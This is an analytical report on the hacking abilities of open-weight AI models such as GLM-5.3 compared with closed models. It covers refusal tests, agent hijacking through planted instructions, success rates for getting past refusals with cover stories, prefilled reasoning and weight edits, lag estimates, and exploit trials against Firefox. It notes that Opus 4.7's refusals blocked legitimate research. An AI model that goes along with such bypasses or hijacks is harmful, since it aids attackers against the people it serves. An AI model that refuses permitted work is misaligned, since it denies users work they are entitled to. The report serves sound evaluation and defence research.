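SaferAI found no refusals, whereas CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests. The wording of the tasks could explain this difference too, since GLM-5.2 also refused nothing when CAISI gave it technical work to do. A claim about whether GLM-5.2 refuses hacking requests is incomplete without a description of the requests.

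Opus 4.7's refusals also blocked legitimate research by SaferAI, and would probably have blocked similar work by a security team. The result is evidence that Opus 4.7's safeguards are much stricter, but not that they are good at telling attackers from defenders.

To measure that ability, evaluators could write pairs of requests that need the same technical work, one with evidence of a legitimate purpose and the other with signs of misuse. A safeguard that could tell them apart would allow most of the legitimate requests and block most of the others. The test would still measure only how well the safeguard responds to the evidence in a request, and an attacker can make up that evidence.

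Z.ai says it tried to make this distinction in GLM-5.3. In a news report on the model's launch, Baptista and Chen describe several layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai designed them to allow bug fixing, cybersecurity teaching and authorised security testing. The screening and monitoring can better account for what a user does over time, but only the training is certain to come with a downloaded copy.

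OpenAI and Anthropic instead check who the user is. Both require organisations to register before using their models that are best at building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration gives the developer information it could not get from the wording of a request. Z.ai could vet the security partners it worked with before GLM-5.3's release, but not the people who downloaded the weights afterwards.

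### Agent hijacking

A model that refuses malicious requests from its user may still be vulnerable to hijacking, because the user's request is harmless and the malicious instruction is hidden in the material the agent reads.

CAISI tests for hijacking in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. It plants an attack in one of these three types of content and checks whether the agent partly or fully carries out one of four malicious tasks, which gives 12 combinations.

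For each model and combination, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on one set of scenarios, then measured the best one on a separate set. This resembles how an attacker would practise before choosing a method, and it avoids reporting a score inflated by luck.

None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in any scenario. But Z.ai could have trained the model to resist publicly known attacks, so the result does not show how it would handle a new one. Chang and colleagues cite a study by Milad Nasr and others that tested 12 defences for language models. Fixed attacks often had success rates near zero, while attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

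CAISI therefore also used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. The system tests one candidate attack at a time, and CAISI tracks the success rate of the best one found so far. Because the search results depend partly on chance, CAISI ran the search five times for each model and reported the median and the spread.

GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. This caution is reasonable because the adaptive test covered only one combination of malicious task and place for the planted text, while the public attacks covered 12.

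The number of attack rounds in a test matters more for an open-weight model, because an attacker can practice on a private copy for as long as they can afford the computing. The best success rate found cannot fall as the search continues, so a short test may make the model look safer than it is.

The attacker's private copy may still differ from the victim's system in its instructions, tools and filters, so an attack that works on one may fail on the other. CAISI compared closed models with their filters on to open-weight models without any. A company using GLM-5.2 could add its own filters, which might reduce the difference between it and the closed models. The Next Web reports that Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. It is not known whether Shieldstral would stop the attacks in CAISI's test.

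Chang and colleagues recommend similar filters, along with strict limits on which other systems a model can reach. They also advise against letting a model's output automatically control services where a mistake could harm security. Following that advice strictly would rule out many agents that companies want to build, so the model's own resistance to attacks remains valuable.

Honest users have good reason to keep a model's resistance to hijacking, so it still matters after a developer publishes the weights. But a company that retrains the model for its own work could weaken this resistance by accident, so it makes sense to repeat the hijacking tests on the version the company plans to use.

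Even a low hijacking rate can be dangerous if many people use the same model. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts would hijack about ten agents if someone sent it to 10,000 of them. Evaluators need many trials to detect a rate that low, because a small test may record no hijackings at all.

### Cover stories and control of the weights

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, separates this range by method. When someone openly asks GLM-5.3 to attack a critical system, it refuses. Anthropic's researchers then tried three ways around the refusal, with 50 runs of each:

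| Method | Success rate | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| A cover story about an authorised exercise | 64% | The request |
| Writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it | 92% | The text the model treats as its own |
| Editing the weights to remove refusals | 100% | The weights |

Fifty runs are enough to show that all three methods often work, but too few to give exact rates. The cover story's true success rate could be from about 49% to 77%, and the edited model's could be as low as 93%. These ranges apply only to situations like the simulated ones.

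Fasano and colleagues add that the attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. According to Vonk, however, only the cover story allowed a direct comparison. Anthropic's interface does not let customers write the beginning of Claude's reasoning, and customers have no access to the model's weights. Claude's resistance to the cover story is evidence that its safeguards handle deceptive requests better, but it resisted the other two methods because Anthropic controls access to the model.

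The figures for plain requests, public jailbreaks and cover stories are the relevant ones for casual misuse. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 will probably stop someone who openly asks for help with a crime and gives up after a refusal. They offer much less protection against someone who invents a legitimate purpose. If GLM-5.3 accepts a cover story 64% of the time, at least one of two independent tries would succeed 87% of the time.

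A person who can describe an exploit-building task in ordinary technical terms may not need a cover story. Describing it that way takes some knowledge of hacking, so refusals may work best against the least skilled users. None of these studies measured how many people give up when a model refuses, and estimating how much misuse refusals prevent would require that number.

Someone who controls the weights can bypass refusals far more reliably. Vonk reports that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to edit GLM-5.3's weights. The edit reduced the model's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no loss of performance on science questions. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do the same for about $1,200.

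Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release. The original model's refusal rate is almost useless for predicting whether these versions will help with an attack.

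## How scores become a lag in months

Refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are public, so defenders want to know how soon a dangerous skill will spread from closed models to ones that anyone can download. Evaluators often answer with a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. They put the models on a common scale, find the first closed model to reach the open-weight model's level, and measure the time between the two releases. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two to ten months, largely because evaluators choose different models, tests and dates.

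### Matching models directly

UK AISI uses the simplest method, which is to give open-weight and closed models the same tasks and look for the closed model with the most similar results. In July 2026, it matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and with the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. CAISI dates GLM-5.2's release to June 16. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025. The lags between release dates are 131 and 204 days, which UK AISI reported as 4 to 7 months.

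The two ends of this range come from different kinds of test, so it is not a margin of error. It also leaves out a worse result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That model matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months. But on the simulated network "The Last Ones", it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its lag there was at least seven months.

UK AISI had found a longer lag, 6 to 10 months, in internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. It did not name those models or give their scores, so outsiders can't check how much the gap narrowed. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored below Claude Opus 4 on both sets of hacking tasks in CAISI's tests. Opus 4 was already five and a half months old when Kimi K2 Thinking came out, so the lag on those tasks was longer than that, which is consistent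 with UK AISI's earlier estimate.

Matching needs few assumptions, but evaluators have to judge how similar two results must be to count as a match, and they can overlook an earlier closed model that would also have matched. In December 2026, UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges. Moonshot published the weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. But Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better on cyber benchmarks than Mythos Preview, which selected organisations had been using since April 7. If Mythos Preview would also have matched Kimi K3.1 Pro on those ranges, the lag would be nearly seven months.

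### Item response theory

CAISI puts models on a numerical scale using item response theory, a method developed for scoring exams. A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may be more capable than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. The method accounts for this by estimating every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the full set of results. CAISI treats AI models as the students and test tasks as the questions.

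It uses the simplest version of the theory, in which a model's chance of succeeding at a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The chance rises towards 100% as ability increases relative to difficulty, and falls towards zero as it decreases. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit its results. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability.

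The models don't all have to take the same tests. If models A and B take one test, and B and C take another, B's results connect the two tests, so A and C can be placed on the same scale. CAISI used this to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the full CTF-Archive set from only some of the challenges.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this model they equal e^(θ − δ), so a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability in points, and 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

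odds = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A gain of 100 points multiplies the odds of success by 10^0.25, or about 1.78. If a model has a 50% chance at a task, the gain raises its odds from 1 to 1 to 1.78 to 1, which is a chance of 1.78/2.78, or about 64%. The same gain raises a 90% chance only to 94%, and a 10% chance to about 16%.

In May 2026, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means its odds of solving any given task should be about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

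CAISI then converted the score into a lag by comparing it with the scores of earlier American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, so CAISI put it about eight months behind. The 95% confidence interval for its score extends 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored about 800 points, the best closed models gained roughly 33 points a month between the releases of GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so 28 points is a little less than a month of progress. The statistical error is therefore small compared with the differences between evaluators.

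The formula gives each model a single ability, which implies that a model stronger at one kind of task is stronger at all of them. This is not quite true of hacking, since Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits but not at CTF puzzles. A single score averages such differences, so adding more puzzles or exploit tasks to the tests could change which model scores higher.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

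Epoch AI combines the results of about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using an adapted version of the method behind its general index of AI ability. The benchmarks include CTF puzzles, exploit building, simulated networks and attacks on websites. The index relies mostly on published results, including figures taken from developers' own reports or read off charts.

Epoch AI adjusts scores so that models aren't penalized for failing tasks that no model could solve. ExploitGym's developers, for example, estimated that only 60–70% of the software flaws in the test allow an attacker to run arbitrary code under its usual settings. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score.

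The index mainly measures exploit building, and only one of its benchmarks focuses on defence. In June 2026, Epoch AI found no test still hard enough to distinguish the best models at discovering flaws in source code. A lag on this index is therefore weak evidence about the lag in finding new flaws, which is the first stage of many attacks.

The index also includes UK AISI's CTF tasks and two of its cyber ranges, so similar conclusions from Epoch AI and UK AISI would be weaker confirmation than if the two had used separate tests.

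In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on this index. It scored about as high as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

### The published estimates

Lyptus Research instead measured task length, meaning how long a person would need to do the tasks that models can handle. According to The Decoder, Lyptus used 291 hacking tasks and found that open models were about 5.7 months behind. It also found that the length of task the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The two figures imply that open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best models could.

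Other estimates cover general ability, including skills such as mathematics and programming. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. He measured the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached a score to the day an open-weight model with that score could be downloaded.

The table gives the main estimates. The lags for GLM-5.2 in the two CAISI rows and for Kimi K3.1 Pro in the UK AISI row come from the release dates of the matched models, because those evaluators named a matching model but didn't give the lag in months.

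| Published | Source | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Leading models, on average | General | 3 months |
| 2026 | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models as a group | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Leading models since January, on average | General | 4 months |
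| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Models from January–September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 |
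| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |
| December 2026 | UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 5 months |

A model's general lag is a poor guide to its cyber lag. GLM-5.2 was closer to the best closed models in hacking than in general ability, while the reverse was true of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two trends can differ too. UK AISI found that the cyber lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four.

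### Why the tests disagree

Four estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag show how much the choice of tests matters. CAISI put the model eight months behind, and UK AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks. DeepSeek's technical paper puts the lag at 3 to 6 months, according to the American think tank CFR. CAISI found that the benchmark results DeepSeek published would imply a lag of only about two months, because they put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

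CAISI's results explain some of this. On three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96–97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92–95%. An evaluator who used only those tests would have concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro had caught up with a model less than three months older. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. It was also well behind on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, and on CTF-Archive.

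CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them because the Chinese model did badly on them, whereas DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. Memorised answers and practice on similar tasks can also raise scores on public benchmarks. If developers of open-weight models benefit more from this than their closed competitors, public benchmarks will make the lag look too short.

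But DeepSeek V4 Pro did poorly on CTF-Archive, which is public, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The mathematics tests may have been too easy to show a large gap, since both models scored above 90%.

CAISI's eight-month estimate also covers more than cyber ability. It gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so cyber made up only a fifth of the result. CAISI also calculated GLM-5.2's cyber ability separately and found that it matched Opus 4.6. This agrees closely with UK AISI, which had matched the same two models on short tasks.

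Changing the number of tokens a model may use can shift the measured lag by more than the lag itself. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That 3.4-fold increase is about 1.76 doublings, or ten months of progress at one doubling every 5.7 months. Giving one side of the comparison five times as many tokens could therefore erase the measured lag or nearly triple it, depending on which side received them.

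In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to using one fixed set of benchmarks for models from different periods. Old tests become too easy for new models, and new tests may be too hard for old models. Item response theory can link tests from different periods, but only if enough models have been tested on both. UK AISI faces the same problem when it compares its 2026 results with those from 2025, so it leaves some of its short tasks out of the comparison.

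### Which dates count

Developers sometimes publish an open-weight model's weights after they announce or release the model. The date the weights are published is the relevant one for misuse by people who run the model privately. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026, two weeks after announcing the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on November 4.

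Closed models can also have more than one relevant date. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders on April 7 without opening it to the public. Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as its open-weight counterpart. GLM-5.3's weights were published about 143 days after that limited release, or a little less than five months. Raschka's method would exclude Mythos Preview because the public could not use it. The count would then start with a later closed model, and the lag would be shorter.

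Companies also have private models that nobody outside has tested, and Raschka notes that these may have reached the same scores earlier. His lags therefore compare what the public can use, and closed developers' technical lead may be longer. Developers of open-weight models also use their models before release, so counting private models would make both dates earlier by unknown amounts.

The lag also depends on the date of the calculation. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, but 93 days behind on December 3, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag will keep growing by a day each day until one appears, so an estimate made on release day gives the shortest lag.

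This may explain part of the difference between Epoch AI's cyber estimate and the others. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3 as level with the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch AI counted back from October. Z.ai had published the weights about seven weeks earlier, and counting from that date would give a lag of about five months, near the middle of UK AISI's July range.

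### Sudden jumps

Closed models do not improve at a steady rate, so the difference in skill that a month of lag represents can be small or large. On CAISI's scale, the best closed models gained roughly 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, and another 261 in the eleven weeks from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

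A new closed model can widen the gap in scores while barely changing the lag in months. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, it was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch AI's general index. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. The gap had grown by more than a quarter, but the lag had grown by only three days, because it is measured from the release of the closed model that Kimi K2.6 had caught up with.

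Dividing the gap in points by the average rate of progress gives a different answer again. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its general index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points in early 2026 equals nearly seven months of progress, but Epoch AI reported a lag of four months. Much of the difference is probably because the top score rises in jumps. If a closed model raises the top score by several points, an open-weight model that later beats the old top score by one point is matched to that closed model's release date, even though it still scores lower.

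Each lag in the table measures how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now. Defenders want to know how long it will be before open-weight models reach the level that closed models have now. That could take longer than the measured lag if the latest closed models have just made an unusually large jump. UK AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

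The July estimate of 4 to 7 months would have been a good forecast. Counted from April 7, when the first organisations got Mythos Preview, it gives a range of early August to early November. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at exploit building in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks, became available to download on November 4. But this was only one round of catching up, and the next could be much slower or faster.

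### Time to prepare

UK AISI presents the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a model with similar capabilities and no effective safeguards. The institute cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and use AI for defence.

Anthropic tried to use this time through Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Someone then has to write a fix for each one, and users have to install it. If that takes longer than the lag, the vulnerability will still be there when attackers get the model.

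The lag compares open-weight models with closed ones, so it does not measure how much harm attackers could do. A four-month lag could separate two models that are useless for hacking or two that can break into a company. The lag would also shrink if closed developers stopped improving their models, even if attackers gained nothing new. In December 2026, UK AISI found that the lag had stayed about the same while open-weight models had become more skilled. Defenders had roughly as much warning as in July, but they had to prepare for more capable attackers.

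Not everyone gets the same amount of time. Participants in Project Glasswing had nearly five months with Mythos Preview before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. A small company outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview to check its own systems, so it depended on its software suppliers to find and fix the flaws in time.

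## Trials on real software and with human users

Fixing a flaw in open-source software can briefly make the flaw easier to exploit, because the code is public and attackers can study the fix before the new version reaches users. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could take advantage of this. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six successive versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

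The Firefox trial is closer to a real attack than a CTF challenge or a cyber range, because about 200 million people use Firefox and nobody had deliberately added a vulnerability for the test. But such trials cost a lot, so researchers have run only a few, on targets they chose themselves.

### Attacking Firefox before the fix arrives

Security researchers call the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers the patch gap. For Firefox, the first part of the gap starts when Mozilla, the browser's maker, adds a fix to its public source code, and ends when it releases a version containing the fix. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaw. The second part lasts from the release until the user installs the new version.

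Users can shorten the time they are vulnerable after a fix is released by updating promptly, but they can do nothing about the time before the release. Epoch AI tested the period before the release, so the attacks would have worked on people who had the newest version of Firefox.

For each version, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version and gave it no more help. The model had to identify which code changes fixed security flaws, choose which flaws to use and build the attack. It succeeded if it produced a web page that, as soon as a visitor opened it, read a file on the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. A criminal could use such an attack to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website.

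The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attack, and the fastest attempt took 12. The six versions were current from September 17 to October 26, so each was the newest for just under a week on average. An attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would typically have had more than four days left before Mozilla released the next version.

GLM-5.3 probably didn't get this result by reproducing fixes from its training data, because Z.ai published the model's weights in August, before the first of the six versions came out.

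Unlike ExploitBench, the trial also tested whether the model could get past a browser's other protections. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used an upcoming fix to work out how to read and change memory inside Firefox, but the protections still blocked access to the file. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that did not work and added stages to the attack until the page could read the file.

All the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, so the model did more than read fixes. Ament and colleagues reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. They expect the fix to make similar attacks harder in the future.

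Six successes in six attempts is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, the lowest success rate that the result leaves plausible, at the one-sided 95% level, would be

p = 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61

But the attempts were not fully independent, because three of the six versions were minor updates to the other three and several attacks relied on the same unpublished flaw. Counting only three independent successes lowers the figure to 37%. The trial is strong evidence that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox in autumn 2026, but much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against later versions.

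### What $1,000 does not cover

Ament and colleagues designed the trial to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. However, they spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. This averages about $17,000 or more for each of the six versions, compared with $1,000 for the final attack alone.

The cost to a real attacker is probably between these figures. Unlike the researchers, an attacker would not need to recreate the information available on a past date. But they would have to learn which tools and instructions worked, and could easily waste money on failed attempts. Once they had a working set-up, they could reuse it on each new version or give it to someone else.

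The researchers' contribution was small but important. They chose the target, defined success, and told the model to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. Someone who had never heard of the patch gap might not think to give that last instruction, although the idea is well known among security specialists.

A criminal would also have to get people to visit the page, avoid detection and use what the attack stole. The offline environment had no real users and no security team. The model also only had to obtain a file, not take full control of the computer.

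GLM-5.3 never refused, and no provider's safeguards intervened, including those on Z.ai's own service. The researchers had presented the work as a security exercise, but say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. If Z.ai's screening and monitoring were running, they missed an attack that took many hours.

### Chrome, Windows and closed models

Epoch AI spent roughly another $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and none succeeded. GLM-5.3 had taken control of V8, one part of Chrome, in the Japanese ExploitBench test. That test left out the browser's other protections, which may be one reason the model did worse against the full browser.

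Ament and colleagues do not regard the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might have helped. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published a few days after the trial appeared.

Closed models have already gone further. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks the company developed with an unreleased internal model. One took control through Chrome after the victim clicked once, and another took control of a Linux system without any action by the victim. The others affected Safari, the Android lock screen and Windows. This suggests that the best closed model could already exploit Chrome when GLM-5.3 failed to, but the comparison is not controlled, because Anthropic used its model to find vulnerabilities, while Epoch AI's trial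 started from published fixes.

An earlier Anthropic study, published in June 2026, is more similar to Epoch AI's. It reported how often Claude Mythos Preview could turn individual fixes into exploits. The bugs became public after the models' training data ended (Axios, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, 2026), so this study also guarded against memorised answers.

| Trial | Model | Starting point | Working exploits |
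|---|---|---|---|
| Ament and colleagues | GLM-5.3 (open) | Six Firefox versions | For all six |
| Ament and colleagues | GLM-5.3 (open) | Chrome | None |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview (closed) | 18 Firefox fixes | 8 |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview (closed) | 21 Windows fixes | 8 |

The Firefox results seem to favour GLM-5.3, which succeeded every time while Mythos Preview succeeded on 44% of fixes. But Epoch AI let the model choose among all the unshipped fixes for each version, and it needed only one that led to a working attack. Suppose that a model can exploit 44% of fixes and that a version has five to choose from. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

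1 − (1 − 0.44)^5 ≈ 0.94

A model no better than Mythos Preview could therefore attack nearly every version. The studies also measured success differently, with Anthropic counting exploits that ran the attacker's code and Epoch AI counting pages that stole a file. Neither study shows which model is better at attacking Firefox. Epoch AI's method is more relevant to Firefox users' safety because an attacker can also choose the easiest flaw.

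The Windows results matter because Microsoft does not publish the source code. An attacker has to compare the compiled program before and after an update, which used to require scarce reverse-engineering expertise. Mythos Preview used 18 of the 21 flaws to crash the system, with the first crash within 31 minutes. It used eight of them to turn an ordinary user's limited access into full control of the machine.

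According to SecurityWeek, Mythos Preview finished all eight exploits within 18 hours. A Windows update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's managed devices, and those devices typically don't restart to complete it until day 11. Axios explains that companies delay updates because their IT teams often test them first to avoid system crashes, and because many fixes require taking systems offline.

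Ament and colleagues have not tested whether an open-weight model can do the same with Windows, but they expect the threat to grow. They recommend that open-source projects keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to the main release faster, and avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

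### Z.ai's list of discovered flaws

Epoch AI's trial began with flaws that Mozilla had already found. Finding new ones is a separate skill, and the largest claim that an open-weight developer's models can do it comes from the developer itself, Z.ai. The company opened a Security Disclosure Ledger when it announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. SC Magazine UK adds that some of the flaws were about 40 years old.

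Finding a previously unknown flaw in a real program is good evidence of a model's skill, because the model can't have memorised a published account of it. By August 18, Z.ai had disclosed 53 such flaws and was keeping another 2,383 under embargo, according to noze, so people outside Z.ai and the affected projects could check only about 2% of them. Embargoes are normal practice because they give a program's maintainers time to write a fix before attackers learn of the flaw, so this one is not a sign that the claims are false.

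News reports also differ on how serious the flaws are. Axios reports that Z.ai rated more than 1,000 as critical or high, while SC Magazine UK describes 1,097 as medium to high, a range that could include many far less urgent flaws. Neither outlet explains how Z.ai assigned the ratings. A maintainer might rate the same flaw differently, because its severity depends on whether an outsider can reach the faulty code and what they could do with it.

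None of these three news reports gives the share of flaws that maintainers accepted. That share can make a large difference, as it did in an earlier project with a closed model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for flaws. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, which led to 22 vulnerabilities, or about one for every five reports. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

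If one in five of Z.ai's 2,436 entries were a distinct vulnerability, the total would still be large, at about 490. The real share could be much higher or lower. Z.ai may have removed weak findings before counting, and some reports that do not describe a vulnerability still help maintainers fix ordinary bugs.

The total also can't be credited to GLM-5.3 alone, since Axios attributes the discoveries to Z.ai's GLM models in general. Judging any one model's ability would require knowing how much code it searched, what the search cost, how many false alarms it raised and how much checking people did. A list of successes is more useful as a record of flaws that need fixing than as a measure of a model's ability. Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for their maintainers, which could help those who can't afford a security team.

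Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after it opened the ledger. From then on, anyone could run the model on the same projects and might rediscover flaws that were still under embargo. Maintainers who first learned of a flaw when the ledger opened therefore had only two weeks to fix it before the weights became public. Their fixes could also help attackers, because a fix in public source code opens a patch gap of the kind GLM-5.3 exploited in Firefox.

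### How much a model helps a person

Tests of a model working alone may miss what it can do with occasional direction from an expert. Fasano and colleagues report that in a session for Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, a researcher directed the model at a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention.

The attention each session needs limits how many attacks one person can supervise. If each session needs less than an hour a day, someone who works eight hours could in principle run at least eight at once. A beginner might need much longer, or fail to notice when the model was following a poor lead. One session also can't show how much time the model saved, because nobody did the same work without it.

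Measuring uplift requires a controlled comparison. The researchers recruit people with similar skills, then assign them at random to work with or without the model. Both groups get the same task, time limit and ordinary tools, including internet access. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group does better merely because it contains more skilled people. The basic result is

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

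If 30% of people succeed alone and 50% succeed with the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Researchers can also compare how long people take or how many stages of an attack they complete, which is useful when few people finish.

For *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), Meta tested whether Llama 3 405B, then its largest open-weight model, helped people complete hacking challenges. It recruited 62 of its own staff, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. Everyone first attempted a challenge with internet access but no language model, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

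The same people worked with and without the model, which reduces the effect of differences in skill, but they all worked without it first. Practice on the first challenge could have made the model look more helpful, while tiredness could have made it look less helpful. Meta could have separated these effects from the model's by having half of the participants start with the model. Meta was also testing its own product, with its own employees as participants.

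A result that is not statistically significant also does not mean the model gave no help. Suppose a trial has 31 people in each of two groups, and half of those without the model succeed. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if more than 80% of those with the model succeeded. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% just as reliably would take about 90 people in each group. Meta's design differed in that it tested each person twice, but the example shows why a small study can miss an improvement that would matter to attackers.

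Llama 3 is also too old for us to infer much about current models from its result. It helped people through conversation, whereas GLM-5.3 can work on an attack for a day or more with almost no direction. The Firefox trial, the ledger and the Anthropic session had no comparison group working without the model, so none of them measures the uplift from a current open-weight model.

A trial in which people use a model to attack real software would have to last longer than an afternoon. GLM-5.3's fastest attack on Firefox took 12 hours, so an afternoon session would end before the model could finish, and participants would seem to gain little from using it. The trial would also need a large enough computing budget, since each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing. Giving 90 people that much would cost $90,000, not including pay or the cost of building a safe target.

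Researchers would also have to decide what the comparison group may use. If its members have no AI model, the trial measures the full benefit of the new one. To measure marginal risk, the comparison group would need the best models already available, because attackers would have those even if the developer kept the new weights private. A model could show a large uplift in the first kind of trial and almost none in the second.

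## Reports of open-weight models in real attacks and defence

Tests show what a model can do with targets and tools that researchers choose. Reports of real attacks can also show which models attackers prefer, whether their methods work against organisations that are trying to stop them, and how much damage the attacks do. In the best evidence from 2026, attackers using one popular hacking tool mostly ran it with cheap DeepSeek models, which suggests that attackers don't simply pick the most capable open-weight model.

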